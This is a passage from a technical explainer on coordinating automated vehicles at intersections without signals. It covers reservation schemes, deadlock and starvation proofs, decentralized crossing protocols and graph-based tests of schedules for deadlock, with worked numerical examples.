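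These results made reservations look far better than signals, but they came from a single junction whose roads all had the same number of lanes. In *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) looked for situations in which first come, first served does worse. In their simplest example, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane local road. In every 6-second step, the junction can let through six main-road cars, two local cars, or three main-road cars and one local car. Six main-road cars and two local cars arrive in each of the first two steps, and none after that.

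A signal can let all twelve main-road cars through first, so the four local cars wait 12 seconds each, a total of 48 seconds. Under first come, first served, three main-road cars and one local car cross in every step. Eight cars wait 6 seconds and four wait 12, a total of 96 seconds. The local cars wait less, but the total delay doubles because each one holds up three lanes of traffic.

Levin and colleagues also simulated three parts of the road network in Austin, Texas. The table gives average travel times at the highest demand they report for each:

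| Network | Existing control | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Two main roads with five signals (Lamar and 38th Street) | 26.4 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Highway with on- and off-ramps and no signals (I-35) | 5.4 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Downtown, with 546 intersections | 15.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

On Lamar and 38th Street, reservations did better than signals only when traffic was light. In heavier traffic, signals did better, probably because reservations let cars from side streets delay those on the main roads and broke up groups of cars that well-timed signals would have kept moving. Downtown, most crossing streets are similar in size, and drivers can take other routes around congestion.

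However, route choice can also make reservations perform worse. In another of their examples, drivers can take a main road in 80 seconds or a local road in 60. A signal at the end of the local road adds almost 30 seconds on average, so drivers choose the main road. Replacing the signal with reservations removes most of that wait, so everyone switches to the local road. It can carry 1,200 cars an hour, but 1,800 arrive, so the queue grows by 600 cars an hour while the main road stays empty. The manager cannot detect the problem because traffic at its junction flows freely.

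All of this counts against first come, first served more than against reservations in general. A manager can imitate a traffic light by confirming only requests that fall in a lane's green phase, so the best reservation policy is never worse than a signal. *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* (Levin, 2017) also attributes much of the lost efficiency to the exchange of requests and rejections, and proposes that the manager assign reservations itself.

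### The blocked leader

A reservation covers the junction but not the lane leading up to it, so cars can still block each other before they enter. Suppose the first car in a lane needs to turn left, and the manager rejects its request because of oncoming traffic. The car slows down. The car behind it is going straight and predicts that it will speed up again soon, so it requests a later slot and gets it. That slot includes tiles the first car needs, so the first car's next request fails too.

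The first car is now waiting for the second car's reservation to be released, and the second car is waiting for the first to get out of its lane. This is a two-car cycle in the wait-for graph. It is also hold and wait, because the second car holds junction tiles while it waits for the road ahead to clear.

Lu and Kim call this a deadlock, which it is if the second car never gives up its claim. Under AIM, a car cancels its reservation when it predicts that it will be late, but it can then book another slot that blocks the first car again, a situation called livelock. In Dresner and Stone's early simulations, lanes stayed congested even after the simulator stopped adding cars. In the worst cases, a single car kept obtaining reservations that blocked the car at the front.

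The obvious remedy is to confirm a car only if every car ahead of it in the lane has a reservation. But an AIM manager doesn't know the order of the cars, because they don't report their positions. Dresner and Stone therefore estimate each car's distance from its request:

distance = arrival speed × time until arrival

When the manager rejects a car's request, it also rejects requests from further back in the same lane. For example, suppose the first car requests to arrive in 3 seconds at 8 meters per second. The manager multiplies these to get an estimated distance of 24 meters. If it rejects the request, 24 meters becomes the limit for that lane. The second car requests to arrive in 4 seconds at 12 meters per second. Its estimated distance is 48 meters, which is beyond the limit, so the manager rejects the request without running a simulation. The limit is removed once the first car gets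 a reservation.

A car stopped at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so no car behind it can get ahead of it in this way. The estimate can be wrong for moving cars, however, and the limit does not affect a reservation that the car behind obtained before the manager first rejected the car in front. Dresner and Stone therefore say only that the rule makes the problem much less likely.

### How DICA avoids deadlock

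Lu and Kim's algorithm, DICA ("Discrete-time occupancies trajectory based Intersection traffic Coordination Algorithm"), eliminates the blocked-leader problem. Detectors at the edge of the junction's radio range, 50 meters from the junction in their simulations, record when each car enters and in which lane. The manager uses these records to track the order of the cars in each lane, and it processes requests only from the first car. The next car becomes first when the one ahead of it begins to enter the junction.

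DICA also doesn't reject requests. A car sends the positions it plans to occupy at each moment, and the manager compares them with the plans it has already confirmed. If there are conflicts, the manager delays the new car enough to avoid the earliest one, and repeats this until none remain. It then sends the car the adjusted plan. The car can always comply by slowing down or, if necessary, stopping at the line.

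Lu and Kim prove by induction that DICA cannot deadlock:

1. At the start, the manager has confirmed no cars, so no confirmed cars can be in deadlock.
2. Suppose that at some later time, all the confirmed cars can cross. The manager now considers a new car, which is first in its lane.
3. No car behind the new one has a confirmation, so the new car cannot be a blocked leader.
4. Confirming the new car does not change any earlier plan, so the cars with earlier confirmations can still cross.
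5. The new car waits only for cars with earlier confirmations. They all leave the junction eventually, so the new car can cross as well.
6. The enlarged group is therefore free of deadlock, and the same reasoning applies to each car that joins it.

The order of confirmation therefore acts as a ranking without ties, which rules out circular wait.

The proof assumes that all vehicles are automated, every message arrives correctly and on time, and every car follows its confirmed plan exactly. If a confirmation gets lost, the manager's schedule shows a car crossing while that car is still waiting at its line. If a car breaks down inside the junction, the cars waiting for it may wait forever, and their confirmed plans are no longer safe. The fifth step also requires free space on the exit roads. A queue from the next junction could stop a confirmed car halfway across, and the proof does not cover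 that case.

All 10,000 cars in one simulation crossed the intersection. Lu and Kim also compared a faster version of DICA with a traffic light whose timing they optimized for each traffic volume. DICA gave shorter average journeys with 100 to 400 cars in ten minutes, but had almost no advantage at 500. In heavy traffic, most cars start from a standstill and DICA often alternates between roads, while a green light lets several cars follow each other without stopping.

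### When a minor road never gets its turn

The proof rules out deadlock, but cars on a side road could still wait indefinitely, which is called starvation. Under AIM, a moving car reserves its slot before it arrives, whereas a car stopped at the line can only request immediate entry. The stopped car also takes longer to cross. If it accelerates at 2 meters per second squared, it occupies the first tile of the earlier example for 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for a car at full speed. If main-road cars use that tile for 0.8 seconds in every 3, it is never free for more than 2.2 seconds, so the manager rejects the stopped car for as long as the stream continues. The same car might have found a slot if it had not had to stop.

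DICA solves this problem by looking for a later slot on the car's behalf. Once the manager has confirmed that slot, main-road cars without a confirmation can only take slots that don't conflict with it. DICA also considers the first cars in all lanes in the order they came into radio range, so a newcomer cannot get ahead of a car that has been waiting longer.

Lu and Kim use this order to prove that no car waits forever. Only a limited number of cars fit within radio range, which limits how many can be ahead of any car there. Their simulated junction has 12 incoming lanes, and a 50-meter stretch of lane holds at most ten 5-meter cars, so a car within range has fewer than 120 others ahead of it. At 50 cars a minute, the heaviest traffic in their tests, its turn comes in less than two and a half minutes. A car in a longer queue first has to get within range, and its place in the order depends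 only on when it does.

Lu and Kim also simulated minor roads with about 30% as much traffic as the major ones. Average journey times were about the same on both, although a few vehicles could still have waited very long. The example with 48 and 96 seconds of delay shows how such equal treatment can increase total delay. A manager that minimizes total delay would make vehicles on minor roads wait, so it needs a maximum waiting time to prevent starvation.

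The opposite imbalance appeared in the I-35 simulation, where long queues formed on the ramps. Levin and colleagues were unsure why, but they suggested that the highway's extra lanes let its cars submit requests at a higher rate than cars on a single-lane ramp.

Human drivers would never get to cross under basic AIM because they cannot send requests. Dresner and Stone combine reservations with traffic lights. Human drivers cross on green, while automated cars may also cross on red if they have a reservation that does not conflict with the green lanes. When half the simulated cars had human drivers, those drivers waited no longer than at ordinary lights. When only 5% did, Dresner and Stone gave a green light to one lane at a time, which left more of the intersection free for automated cars. Average delay fell sharply, but in light traffic human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights.

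Emergency vehicles justify an exception to equal treatment. While one approaches, the AIM manager can restrict new reservations to its lane, so that the cars in front of it clear the way. Other lanes have to wait, and could starve if emergency vehicles kept coming. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (Lu, 2018) extends DICA with a search for a vehicle order that gets the emergency vehicle through quickly and delays the others as little as possible.

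### Cars that drift from their schedule

Wind, slopes and inaccurate models of its engine or brakes can make a car miss its slot. Some managers assign each car a speed to hold until it reaches the junction. If a headwind slows such a car by half a meter per second for two seconds, it falls one meter behind. When the wind stops, the car returns to the assigned speed but remains one meter behind.

Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava, in *RIM*, have the manager assign an arrival time and an arrival speed instead. The car calculates where it should be at every moment until then and corrects its position as it drives, so it can make up the lost meter. To keep acceleration and braking gentle, it chooses the trajectory with the smallest total of squared acceleration over time. The result is an acceleration that changes at a constant rate:

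*a*(t) = *A*t + *B*

The car's current position and speed and its assigned arrival time and speed determine *A* and *B*. Suppose a car 100 meters from the junction is driving at 15 meters per second and must arrive in 8 seconds at 12 meters per second. Then *A* is 0.1875 and *B* is −1.125. The car first brakes at 1.125 meters per second squared, then gradually eases off the brakes until its speed reaches a minimum of about 11.6 meters per second after 6 seconds. It then speeds up slightly and arrives at 12 meters per second.

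Khayatian and colleagues tested the scheme with physical cars at one-tenth scale. In one run under speed assignment, a car 0.6 meters long entered the junction 0.54 meters away from its expected position. With model errors of up to 10% and a constant disturbance to the motor, RIM reduced the position error by a factor of 18 on average compared with Crossroads, a speed-assignment scheme that corrects for message delays.

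RIM also let 2.7 times as many cars through on average, but much of that gain comes from how it handles turning cars. Under Crossroads, a car that will turn must approach at the low speed it needs for the turn, while under RIM it can approach quickly and slow down just before the junction. The gain would therefore be smaller at a junction with little turning traffic.

Position tracking works only while the car has enough power and braking in reserve to catch up. A burst tire or failed brakes would exceed any normal safety margin. Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, in *R2IM*, consider such a "rogue" car, which may speed up, stop suddenly or take a different exit from the one it announced. Cameras at the junction compare each car's position with its plan, and the manager declares an emergency if the difference is too large. Other cars then brake if they can still stop before the junction.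 The distance they need, measured from the center of the car, is

*v*² / (2 × braking rate) + half the car's length

At 12.5 meters per second, with a braking rate of 4.5 meters per second squared and a 5-meter car, this distance is about 20 meters. R2IM increases it to allow for computing and message delays. It also spaces cars far enough apart that a single rogue car cannot cause a collision inside the junction. The guarantee does not cover two rogue cars at once, and the extra spacing reduces the capacity that AIM gains by letting cars pass close together.

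### What happens when the manager fails

Losing individual messages is fairly harmless under AIM. A car that does not receive a confirmation acts as if it has no reservation and sends another request. If the manager did send a confirmation, the reserved slot may go unused, but no car enters without permission.

If the manager stops working, cars with confirmed reservations can still cross, since their slots do not conflict. All others have to stop at the line. In RIM, a car that gets no answer keeps repeating its request and slows down as its distance to the line approaches its stopping distance. R2IM is stricter, because even cars with a confirmed plan regularly ask the manager whether there is an emergency. If they get no answer, they treat this as an emergency. Each car then brakes if it can still stop, and otherwise continues on its planned trajectory.

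A crash during an outage is more dangerous. Inside an AIM junction, cars normally ignore vehicles on crossing paths because a planned near miss looks like an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone simulated crashes at a junction with six lanes in each direction. An average of 90.9 cars crashed when the manager kept granting reservations. The average fell to 3.2 when the manager stopped granting them, and to 1.8 when it also sent an emergency message that every car received.

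These simulations did not include a failed manager, but they suggest what might happen if one failed. A manager that is switched off cannot grant reservations, so the result should be closer to 3.2 than to 90.9. The result is much worse if the manager keeps working but fails to detect the crash. *A safe and robust autonomous intersection management system* reduces dependence on the manager by letting cars use their own sensors to avoid collisions while the manager assigns their speeds.

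A manager that restarts without its record of reservations could give one car a slot that another already holds. It therefore has to either preserve the record through a restart or wait until all earlier reservations have expired before it confirms new ones.

If the manager stays down, the waiting cars are safe but stuck, because AIM, RIM and R2IM do not let them cross without it, and resending requests does not help. Strictly speaking, this is not deadlock, because the cars are waiting for the manager and not for each other. The junction needs a fallback, such as traffic lights with a separate controller or a protocol that lets the vehicles agree on a crossing order themselves. The cars also need a common rule for when to switch to the fallback, or some will follow it while others are still waiting for the manager.

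## Intersections where vehicles settle the order themselves

Most junctions will never have an intersection manager, and those that do need a fallback for when it fails. Vehicles can settle the crossing order without one if each broadcasts its arrival time and path. Each vehicle then calculates the order itself, and they all get the same result if they apply the same rules to the same data.

### Three messages and one ranking

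Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Reliable Intersection Protocols Using Vehicular Networks*, describe a family of such protocols from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors. Every car has the same digital map, which divides the junction into numbered cells. A car broadcasts ten times a second, and its position determines which of three messages it sends:

- ENTER, from 20 meters before the junction. It gives the car's identity, lane and exit road, its arrival and exit times, and the cells it will occupy in order, with the time it expects to reach each one.
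- CROSS, inside the junction. It has the same fields, but the list shrinks as the car leaves cells behind.
- EXIT, after the junction. It contains only the car's identity, a message number and the message type.

A car that receives an ENTER or CROSS message compares the sender's list of cells with its own. If the lists have no cell in common, both cars can cross at the same time. Otherwise, the lower-ranked car gives way. The car that arrived earlier ranks higher. If they arrived at nearly the same time, the car on the main road ranks higher, and the vehicle identification number breaks any remaining tie.

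In the group's cautious early protocol, the lower-ranked car stops before the junction until the other has left it. Under the Maximum Progression Intersection Protocol (MP-IP), it may drive in and stop just before the first cell the two cars share. Suppose the four cars that blocked each other in the first example of a deadlock arrive in the order northbound, eastbound, southbound, westbound:

| Rank | Car | Quarters it needs | Conflict with a higher-ranked car | What it does |
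|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northbound | Southeast, northeast | None | Drives straight through |
| 2 | Eastbound | Southwest, southeast | Northbound, in the southeast | Enters the southwest and stops |
| 3 | Southbound | Northwest, southwest | Eastbound, in the southwest | Enters the northwest and stops |
| 4 | Westbound | Northeast, northwest | Northbound and southbound | Stops at its line |

When the northbound car leaves the southeast quarter, it drops that quarter from its next CROSS message. The eastbound car then moves into it, and the southbound car moves into the quarter the eastbound car has left. Three cars are in the crossing at once, but they form a queue. The fourth car has to stay out because it would turn the queue into a loop, with each car waiting for the next.

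Azimi and colleagues prove that MP-IP never deadlocks. A deadlock would require a ring of cars in which each blocks another. The highest-ranked car in the ring would have to be blocked by a lower-ranked car standing in the next cell it needs. But MP-IP bars a car from every cell on a higher-ranked car's list, so no such ring can exist.

The proof requires all cars to use one ranking without ties, and newcomers must not outrank cars already inside the junction. Ranking by arrival ensures this, but the researchers also tried giving priority to the busier road, which reduced average delay in heavy traffic. A newcomer on that road could then outrank a car already standing in a cell the newcomer needs. The proof would hold only if cars inside the junction kept their rank.

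The advanced version, AMP-IP, lets a lower-ranked car pass through the shared cell first if it will arrive there at least 2 seconds before the other car. The 2 seconds come from the time a car needs to cross a 5-meter cell from a standstill at 3 meters per second squared:

√(2 × 5 / 3) ≈ 1.83 seconds, rounded up to 2

This covers only the width of the cell. A 5-meter car must travel 10 meters before its rear is clear, which takes about 2.6 seconds at the same acceleration. The margin is therefore too short for a car starting from rest at the edge of the cell, but ample for one already moving.

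In simulations of a junction with two lanes in each direction, the cautious protocol reduced average delay by 49% compared with a traffic light whose green phases each lasted 10 seconds. MP-IP reduced it by 71% and AMP-IP by 86%. The comparison favors the protocols, because the light kept the same timing at every traffic volume. When Lu and Kim compared their reservation scheme with a light they had optimized for each volume, the scheme's advantage almost disappeared in heavy traffic.

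### When silence looks like an empty road

Under these protocols, a car crosses if it receives no messages. It cannot tell an empty junction from one where a building blocks the radio signals of a car around the corner. Azimi and colleagues show a simulated collision that happened this way. One car was turning left, and a second, which arrived slightly later to go straight on, never received the first car's messages.

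One received message is enough to prevent this. The researchers assume that a car can still stop in time if a message reaches it within a window of at least half a second, which is long enough to send five. If half of all messages are lost, all five fail about 3% of the time. A lane-change negotiation with a half-second timeout fails equally often, but there the cars only miss a gap.

Faster cars also have less than half a second to decide. A car at 45 km/h that brakes at 4.5 meters per second squared needs 17.4 meters to stop. If it receives its first message 20 meters from the junction, it has only 2.6 meters, or 0.2 seconds, before it must brake, which is enough time for two messages. At this braking rate, a car has half a second only if it is traveling below about 40 km/h. The simulations produced no collisions at any tested traffic volume, but Azimi and colleagues still recommend combining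 radio with cameras and radar where message loss is high.

In *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008), cars start the exchange much earlier. They broadcast from 75 meters away, which gives the same car more than 4 seconds to receive a message before it must brake. Each car repeatedly broadcasts a Claim, which contains its lane, its turn, its arrival and exit times, and whether it is stopped at the junction. It must broadcast a claim for at least 0.4 seconds before entering, and it can withdraw the claim with a Cancel message. All cars must have the same list of which paths are compatible, since a car that wrongly considers two paths compatible would enter beside a car it should wait for.

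A claim from a stopped car always takes priority over one from a moving car. A car that has had to stop on a side road therefore enters before the main-road traffic, whereas under basic AIM it might wait indefinitely. A moving car could gain time by falsely claiming to be stopped, so VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest random checks with penalties.

Between two moving cars, the one that will exit earlier has priority. Between two stopped cars, priority goes to the one on the right. If that doesn't settle the order, it goes to the one that is not turning, and then to the one with the lower identification number. The right-hand rule compares cars only in pairs, so it does not produce an overall ranking. When four cars are stopped, each car's claim to a time in the intersection can override the claim of the car on its left. A car whose claim is overridden picks a later time, and the first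 car to do so before the others breaks the cycle. If all four pick new times at once, their claims may overlap again.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated a junction with one lane in each direction. Below 0.2 vehicles per second, cars had almost no delay, compared with about 3 seconds at a four-way stop and 18 at a traffic light. Queues began to build at about 0.4 vehicles per second. They also varied message loss in half-hour runs at 0.3 vehicles per second. The system worked normally below 40% loss. Between 40% and 60%, 5 of 1,200 runs had a collision, and at 70%, 7 of 200 did.

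### When each car thinks the other was first

Aoki and Rajkumar describe how two cars that arrive almost together can each rank itself below the other. This can happen only if the cars compare different numbers. If both compare the same two time stamps, it can't happen even when a clock is wrong, as with competing requests for a gap. However, there are several ways the cars can still end up with different numbers.

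Two cars can both give way if one revises its arrival time and the other misses the update. For example, car A announces that it will arrive at 5.0 seconds, and car B announces 5.1. Car A then slows slightly and sends a new time of 5.2, but car B misses that message. Car A compares 5.2 with 5.1 and gives way, while car B compares 5.1 with the old 5.0 and also gives way. The disagreement ends when car B receives car A's next message, usually within a tenth of a second.

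Disagreement lasts longer when cars time each other's arrivals with their own sensors. Suppose car A arrives before car B. If A's timing error favors B and is larger than the gap between their arrivals, A calculates that B came first and waits. If B correctly calculates that A came first, B waits too. An error in one car is therefore enough to make both wait, and the closer together they arrive, the smaller that error can be.

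A position error shifts a car's estimated arrival by the error divided by its speed:

| Speed near the line | Shift from a 1-meter error | Shift from a 3-meter error |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 0.08 s | 0.24 s |
| 7 m/s (25 km/h) | 0.14 s | 0.43 s |
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |

Satellite positioning without corrections is commonly off by a few meters. If car A approaches its line at 2 meters per second and estimates its position as 3 meters too far back, it records its arrival 1.5 seconds late. It then gives way to a car that arrived up to 1.5 seconds after it, while that car, if its own measurements are correct, gives way to car A.

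Clock errors matter less. A clock set by satellite is accurate to far less than a millisecond, and a quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is only 72 milliseconds off after an hour without a signal. The error cancels out if a car times both arrivals on its own clock. It causes a standoff only when one car compares the time stamps and the other relies on what it observed. Suppose car A arrives 0.05 seconds before car B, but its clock is 0.1 seconds fast. Car A gives way because its stamp is later than car B's, and car B also gives way because it observed car A arriving first.

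How often both cars wait depends on the typical error in their estimates of the interval between their arrivals. Suppose each car's error is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. Both cars then wait in 25% of cases if they arrive at exactly the same time, 13% if they arrive 0.25 seconds apart, and 2% if they arrive 0.5 seconds apart. Equally often, each car believes it arrived first and both set off, so their sensors have to prevent a collision.

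Even if close arrivals count as ties, a small measurement error can cause deadlock by making two cars disagree about whether they tied. Suppose arrivals within 0.5 seconds of each other count as a tie, which the car on the main road wins. A side-road car arrives half a second before a main-road car. The side-road car measures a gap of 0.48 seconds, treats this as a tie and waits. The main-road car measures 0.52 seconds, treats the side-road car as first and also waits.

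With three cars, the tie window can cause deadlock even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose A, B and C arrive at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. In a tie the car with the lower identification number goes first, and C has the lowest number and A the highest. A and B tie, so A waits for B. B and C tie, so B waits for C. A and C arrive too far apart to tie, so C waits for A. This is a circular wait, and the MP-IP proof does not cover it because the three cars have no common ranking. Azimi and colleagues do not specify how close two arrivals must be to count as a tie. A safe choice is to round every broadcast arrival time down to a fixed half-second slot, then compare slots, roads and identification numbers in that order. This always gives a single ranking, which in this example is B, A, C.

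*Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that limits when cars can change their decisions. When a car comes within 5 meters of the junction's center, it records and broadcasts the time, then commits to going or yielding. A car that yields reconsiders only after the conflicting car has left. A lower-ranked car may still go first if it fits into a gap.

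In two of their simulations, the only difference was whether one of four cars started 45 or 44 meters from the center, a difference of 0.14 seconds at its initial speed. Starting at 44 meters changed the crossing order, and the last car left after 12.5 seconds instead of 17.2. Under strict first come, first served, the last car left after 17.1 seconds in both cases. The simulated cars followed their paths perfectly, but on a real road, a position error of one meter could determine which outcome occurs.

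If both cars end up waiting, they are outside the junction, so neither has to reverse. They can decide which goes first just by drawing random numbers, as Aoki and Rajkumar propose.

Position error also reduces the safety margins, and the first version of the Carnegie Mellon protocols did not account for it. In *STIP*, Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) studied the inaccuracy of common GPS receivers, proposed changes to keep the protocols safe and efficient despite it, and extended the protocols to roundabouts.

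### Crossing in a fixed pattern

Cars can avoid conflicts over which arrived first by following a timetable. In *Ballroom Intersection Protocol*, Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues (2015) propose synchronous driving, in which cars time their approach to fit a repeating pattern and cross without stopping.

The four-quarter crossing is a convenient illustration. As in the reservation example, each car goes straight on at 45 km/h, occupies a quarter for 0.8 seconds and enters its second quarter 0.4 seconds after its first. If the cars enter 0.4 seconds apart, in clockwise order around the crossing, they fit together exactly:

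| Car | First quarter (seconds) | Second quarter (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound | Southeast, 0.0–0.8 | Northeast, 0.4–1.2 |
| Eastbound | Southwest, 0.4–1.2 | Southeast, 0.8–1.6 |
| Southbound | Northwest, 0.8–1.6 | Southwest, 1.2–2.0 |
| Westbound | Northeast, 1.2–2.0 | Northwest, 1.6–2.4 |

The pattern repeats when the next northbound car enters at 1.6 seconds, so four cars cross every 1.6 seconds and no quarter of the intersection is ever empty. Requiring a margin of at least 0.2 seconds between cars lengthens the pattern to 2.4 seconds and cuts capacity by a third.

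All cars must know the pattern, when it starts and what speed to drive. They don't need a ranking, so they cannot disagree about one. But a car 0.2 seconds off schedule is 2.5 meters out of place and has used up the whole margin. This brings two cars close to a collision, whereas a similar error in an arrival-order protocol might make them both wait.

A car that has to stop is hard to fit back into the pattern. Accelerating from rest at 2 meters per second squared, it needs 3.2 seconds to clear the first quarter of the intersection it enters, and the pattern leaves no quarter free for that long. Other cars have to skip their turns to let it through, so the protocol needs a way to suspend the pattern. A fixed pattern also wastes capacity when traffic is uneven, because an empty side road keeps its slots.

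Synchronous crossing can also be centralized. *Synchronous Management of Mixed Traffic at Signalized Intersections towards Sustainable Road Transportation* (Reddy, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) applies a synchronous protocol at junctions with traffic signals, so that human drivers can take part.

### Virtual traffic lights

A third approach puts one car in charge for a short time. *Virtual Traffic Lights* (2018) describes a scheme in which cars with short-range radios decide the right of way among themselves, without roadside equipment.

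In the usual scheme, cars that detect a conflict ahead elect a leader, typically one that is near the junction and has to stop anyway. The leader gives its own lane a red light and broadcasts which lanes have green. The other cars display the signal to their drivers or obey it automatically. Before its own lane turns green, the leader hands the role to a car in a lane that is about to get red.

The cars only have to agree on who leads and what the current signal is, which is much less than a full schedule of cells and times, so electing the leader is the critical step. In *Advanced Leader Election for Virtual Traffic Lights*, Hagenauer, Baldemaier and colleagues developed election algorithms and examined them with a focus on the wireless network between the cars.

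If a corner building splits the cars into two groups that cannot receive each other's messages, each group can elect its own leader, and both leaders may give a green signal to conflicting lanes. This is dangerous because every car is receiving a valid signal. A common tie-break, such as keeping the leader with the lower identification number, removes one of the leaders, but only once the two groups are in contact. If a leader drives off and its handover message gets lost, the junction has no leader. This is harmless if cars treat a missing signal as red and elect a new leader after a short timeout.

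### The Barcelona trial

Nearly all of these results come from simulation. Pons Serra, Codina Bartumeus and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona tested coordination on a controlled test track (*Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections*, 2025). Their priority-based system for a junction without signals used Maneuver Coordination Messages, a message type that ETSI is standardizing. The messages also carried the trajectories of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, so the system could account for them when planning the vehicles' maneuvers.

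Vehicles that coordinated crossed in less time and with a lower risk of collision than vehicles in a baseline without cooperation. In a second set of tests, vehicles negotiated in complex situations involving vulnerable road users. The vehicles crossed safely, but coordination took extra time.

The trial is good evidence that maneuver messages work with real radios at a real junction layout. It is weaker evidence for decentralized ordering, because the cooperative algorithm was centralized. The trial also ran on a test track, without the unequipped cars and crowded radio channel of a city junction.

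### Compared with a central manager

The clearest advantage of doing without a manager is lower cost. Azimi and colleagues consider a computer at every junction impractical because of the expense, and VanMiddlesworth and colleagues propose managers for busy junctions and claims exchanged between vehicles for small ones. However, some of the cost moves to the vehicles, since every car needs a working radio, accurate positioning and the same map data. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest that human drivers could yield to all approaching automated cars, but this is tolerable only in light traffic.

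A junction without a manager has no central computer whose failure could shut it down, but one broken-down car can still block it. Under MP-IP, a high-ranked car that breaks down at its line and keeps sending ENTER messages blocks every lower-ranked car whose path crosses its own. A manager could cancel that car's reservation, but in a decentralized scheme the other cars must all treat the stopped car the same way, or some will drive on while others keep waiting.

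DICA and MP-IP offer about equally strong guarantees against deadlock. Both proofs rely on a strict order among the cars and assume that every message arrives. At a managed junction, a car needs confirmation to enter, so a lost message delays it. In the broadcast protocols, a car enters unless it receives a reason not to, so a lost message can cause a collision. Casimiro and colleagues avoid this by requiring explicit permission from each competing vehicle, but their vehicles rely on a cloud service to identify those competitors.

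VanMiddlesworth and colleagues designed their protocol so that the same car can use both approaches. A car knows from experience whether a junction has a manager. If it has never been there, it tries to contact one, and if it gets no reply, it broadcasts claims instead. This stops working when a manager fails, because cars that know the junction keep waiting for a confirmation while newcomers get no reply and start to cross by claims.

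## Testing a crossing schedule for circular waits

DICA and MP-IP avoid deadlock by putting all vehicles in one order and applying it everywhere in the junction. A scheduler can often save time by setting the order separately for each conflict zone, so that different cars can go first in different zones. But this can create a circular wait, so the scheduler has to test the whole schedule before any car moves.

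### Three cars and three zones

Suppose cars A, B and C share three conflict zones, and the scheduler has decided that

- A goes before B in zone 1,
- B goes before C in zone 2, and
- C goes before A in zone 3.

B drives through zone 1 and then zone 2, and C drives through zone 2 and then zone 3. If A needs zone 3 before zone 1, no car can ever enter the junction, because A waits for C to clear zone 3, C waits for B to clear zone 2, and B waits for A to clear zone 1.

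If A passes through zone 1 first, it can start immediately. B then drives through zones 1 and 2, C drives through zones 2 and 3, and A enters zone 3 last. All three cars get through as long as A can wait between zones 1 and 3. If A has to wait inside zone 1, B cannot enter, and the cars deadlock again.

This can easily happen with a left turn. A is in front of B in the same lane. A will turn left across the middle of the junction, B will go straight on, and C is coming from the right. The schedule sends B ahead of C and C ahead of A, but B is stuck behind A.

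### How a graph reveals the deadlock

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Graph-Based Modeling, Scheduling, and Verification for Intersection Management of Intelligent Vehicles*, developed a test for such schedules. They start with a timing conflict graph, which has a node for each vehicle in each zone it will use, such as "A in zone 1". An arrow means that one event comes before another, so it points the opposite way to an arrow in a wait-for graph. There are three kinds:

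- Path arrows follow a vehicle from each zone to its next one.
- Lane arrows connect vehicles from the same lane that use the same zone. The vehicle in front always goes first.
- Choice arrows connect vehicles from different lanes that use the same zone. They come in pairs, one in each direction, and the scheduler sets the order by removing one arrow from each pair.

If A needs zone 3 before zone 1, the arrows form a loop:

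A in 3 → A in 1 → B in 1 → B in 2 → C in 2 → C in 3 → A in 3

Every event in the loop would have to happen before itself, so none of them can happen. If A passes zone 1 first, the arrow between A's two nodes reverses and the loop disappears. But the cars still deadlock if A has to wait in zone 1, so a timing conflict graph without loops does not prove that a schedule avoids deadlock.

The graph doesn't show this deadlock because it records the order in which cars use a zone, but not that a car keeps its zone until it can move into the next. Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Job-Shop Scheduling for Intelligent Intersection Management*, call this the blocking constraint. They compare a junction to a workshop in which jobs pass from machine to machine. Unlike an unfinished part, which a worker can set aside to free a machine, a car can't be moved out of the way to free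 a conflict zone.

Lin and colleagues therefore derive a second graph, the resource conflict graph, whose nodes are moves from one zone to the next. If one vehicle uses a zone before another, arrows lead from the first vehicle's moves into and out of that zone to the second vehicle's moves into and out of it. Arrows also connect each vehicle's successive moves. When A has to wait in zone 1, this graph does contain a loop:

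A from 1 to 3 → B from 1 to 2 → C from 2 to 3 → A from 1 to 3

Lin and colleagues prove that a schedule has a deadlock if and only if its resource conflict graph has a loop. Each arrow between two vehicles means that one must leave a shared zone before the other can enter, so vehicles in a loop block each other. Conversely, if a vehicle can never make its move, another move must be blocking it, and that move must be blocked by another in turn. The number of moves is finite, so this chain eventually returns to an earlier move and forms a loop.

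### How the scheduler chooses an order

In the left-turn example, A always goes before B in zone 1 because they share a lane. The scheduler can still choose who goes first in zones 2 and 3, which gives four possible schedules. Suppose all three cars are ready at once, each takes 1 second to cross a zone and 0.1 seconds to move into its next one, and 0.2 seconds must pass between one car leaving a zone and another entering it. The schedules then compare as follows:

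| First in zone 2 | First in zone 3 | Last car leaves after |
|---|---|---|
| B | C | Never (deadlock) |
| B | A | 5.6 seconds |
| C | C | 4.5 seconds |
| C | A | 3.4 seconds |

In the fastest schedule, A and C enter the junction together, A clears zone 3 just ahead of C, and B follows.

Each additional pair of choice arrows doubles the number of schedules, so a scheduler cannot try them all at a busy junction. The algorithm of Lin and colleagues estimates how much each choice arrow would delay the last vehicle. It removes the arrow with the largest estimated delay, keeps the opposite one and runs the deadlock test. If it finds a deadlock, it swaps the two arrows and tests again.

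Sometimes both directions cause a deadlock because of earlier choices. The algorithm then splits the vehicles in half by arrival time, gives the earlier half priority in every shared zone, and schedules each half separately. It can repeat the split until each group has only one vehicle, so it always finds a schedule without deadlock.

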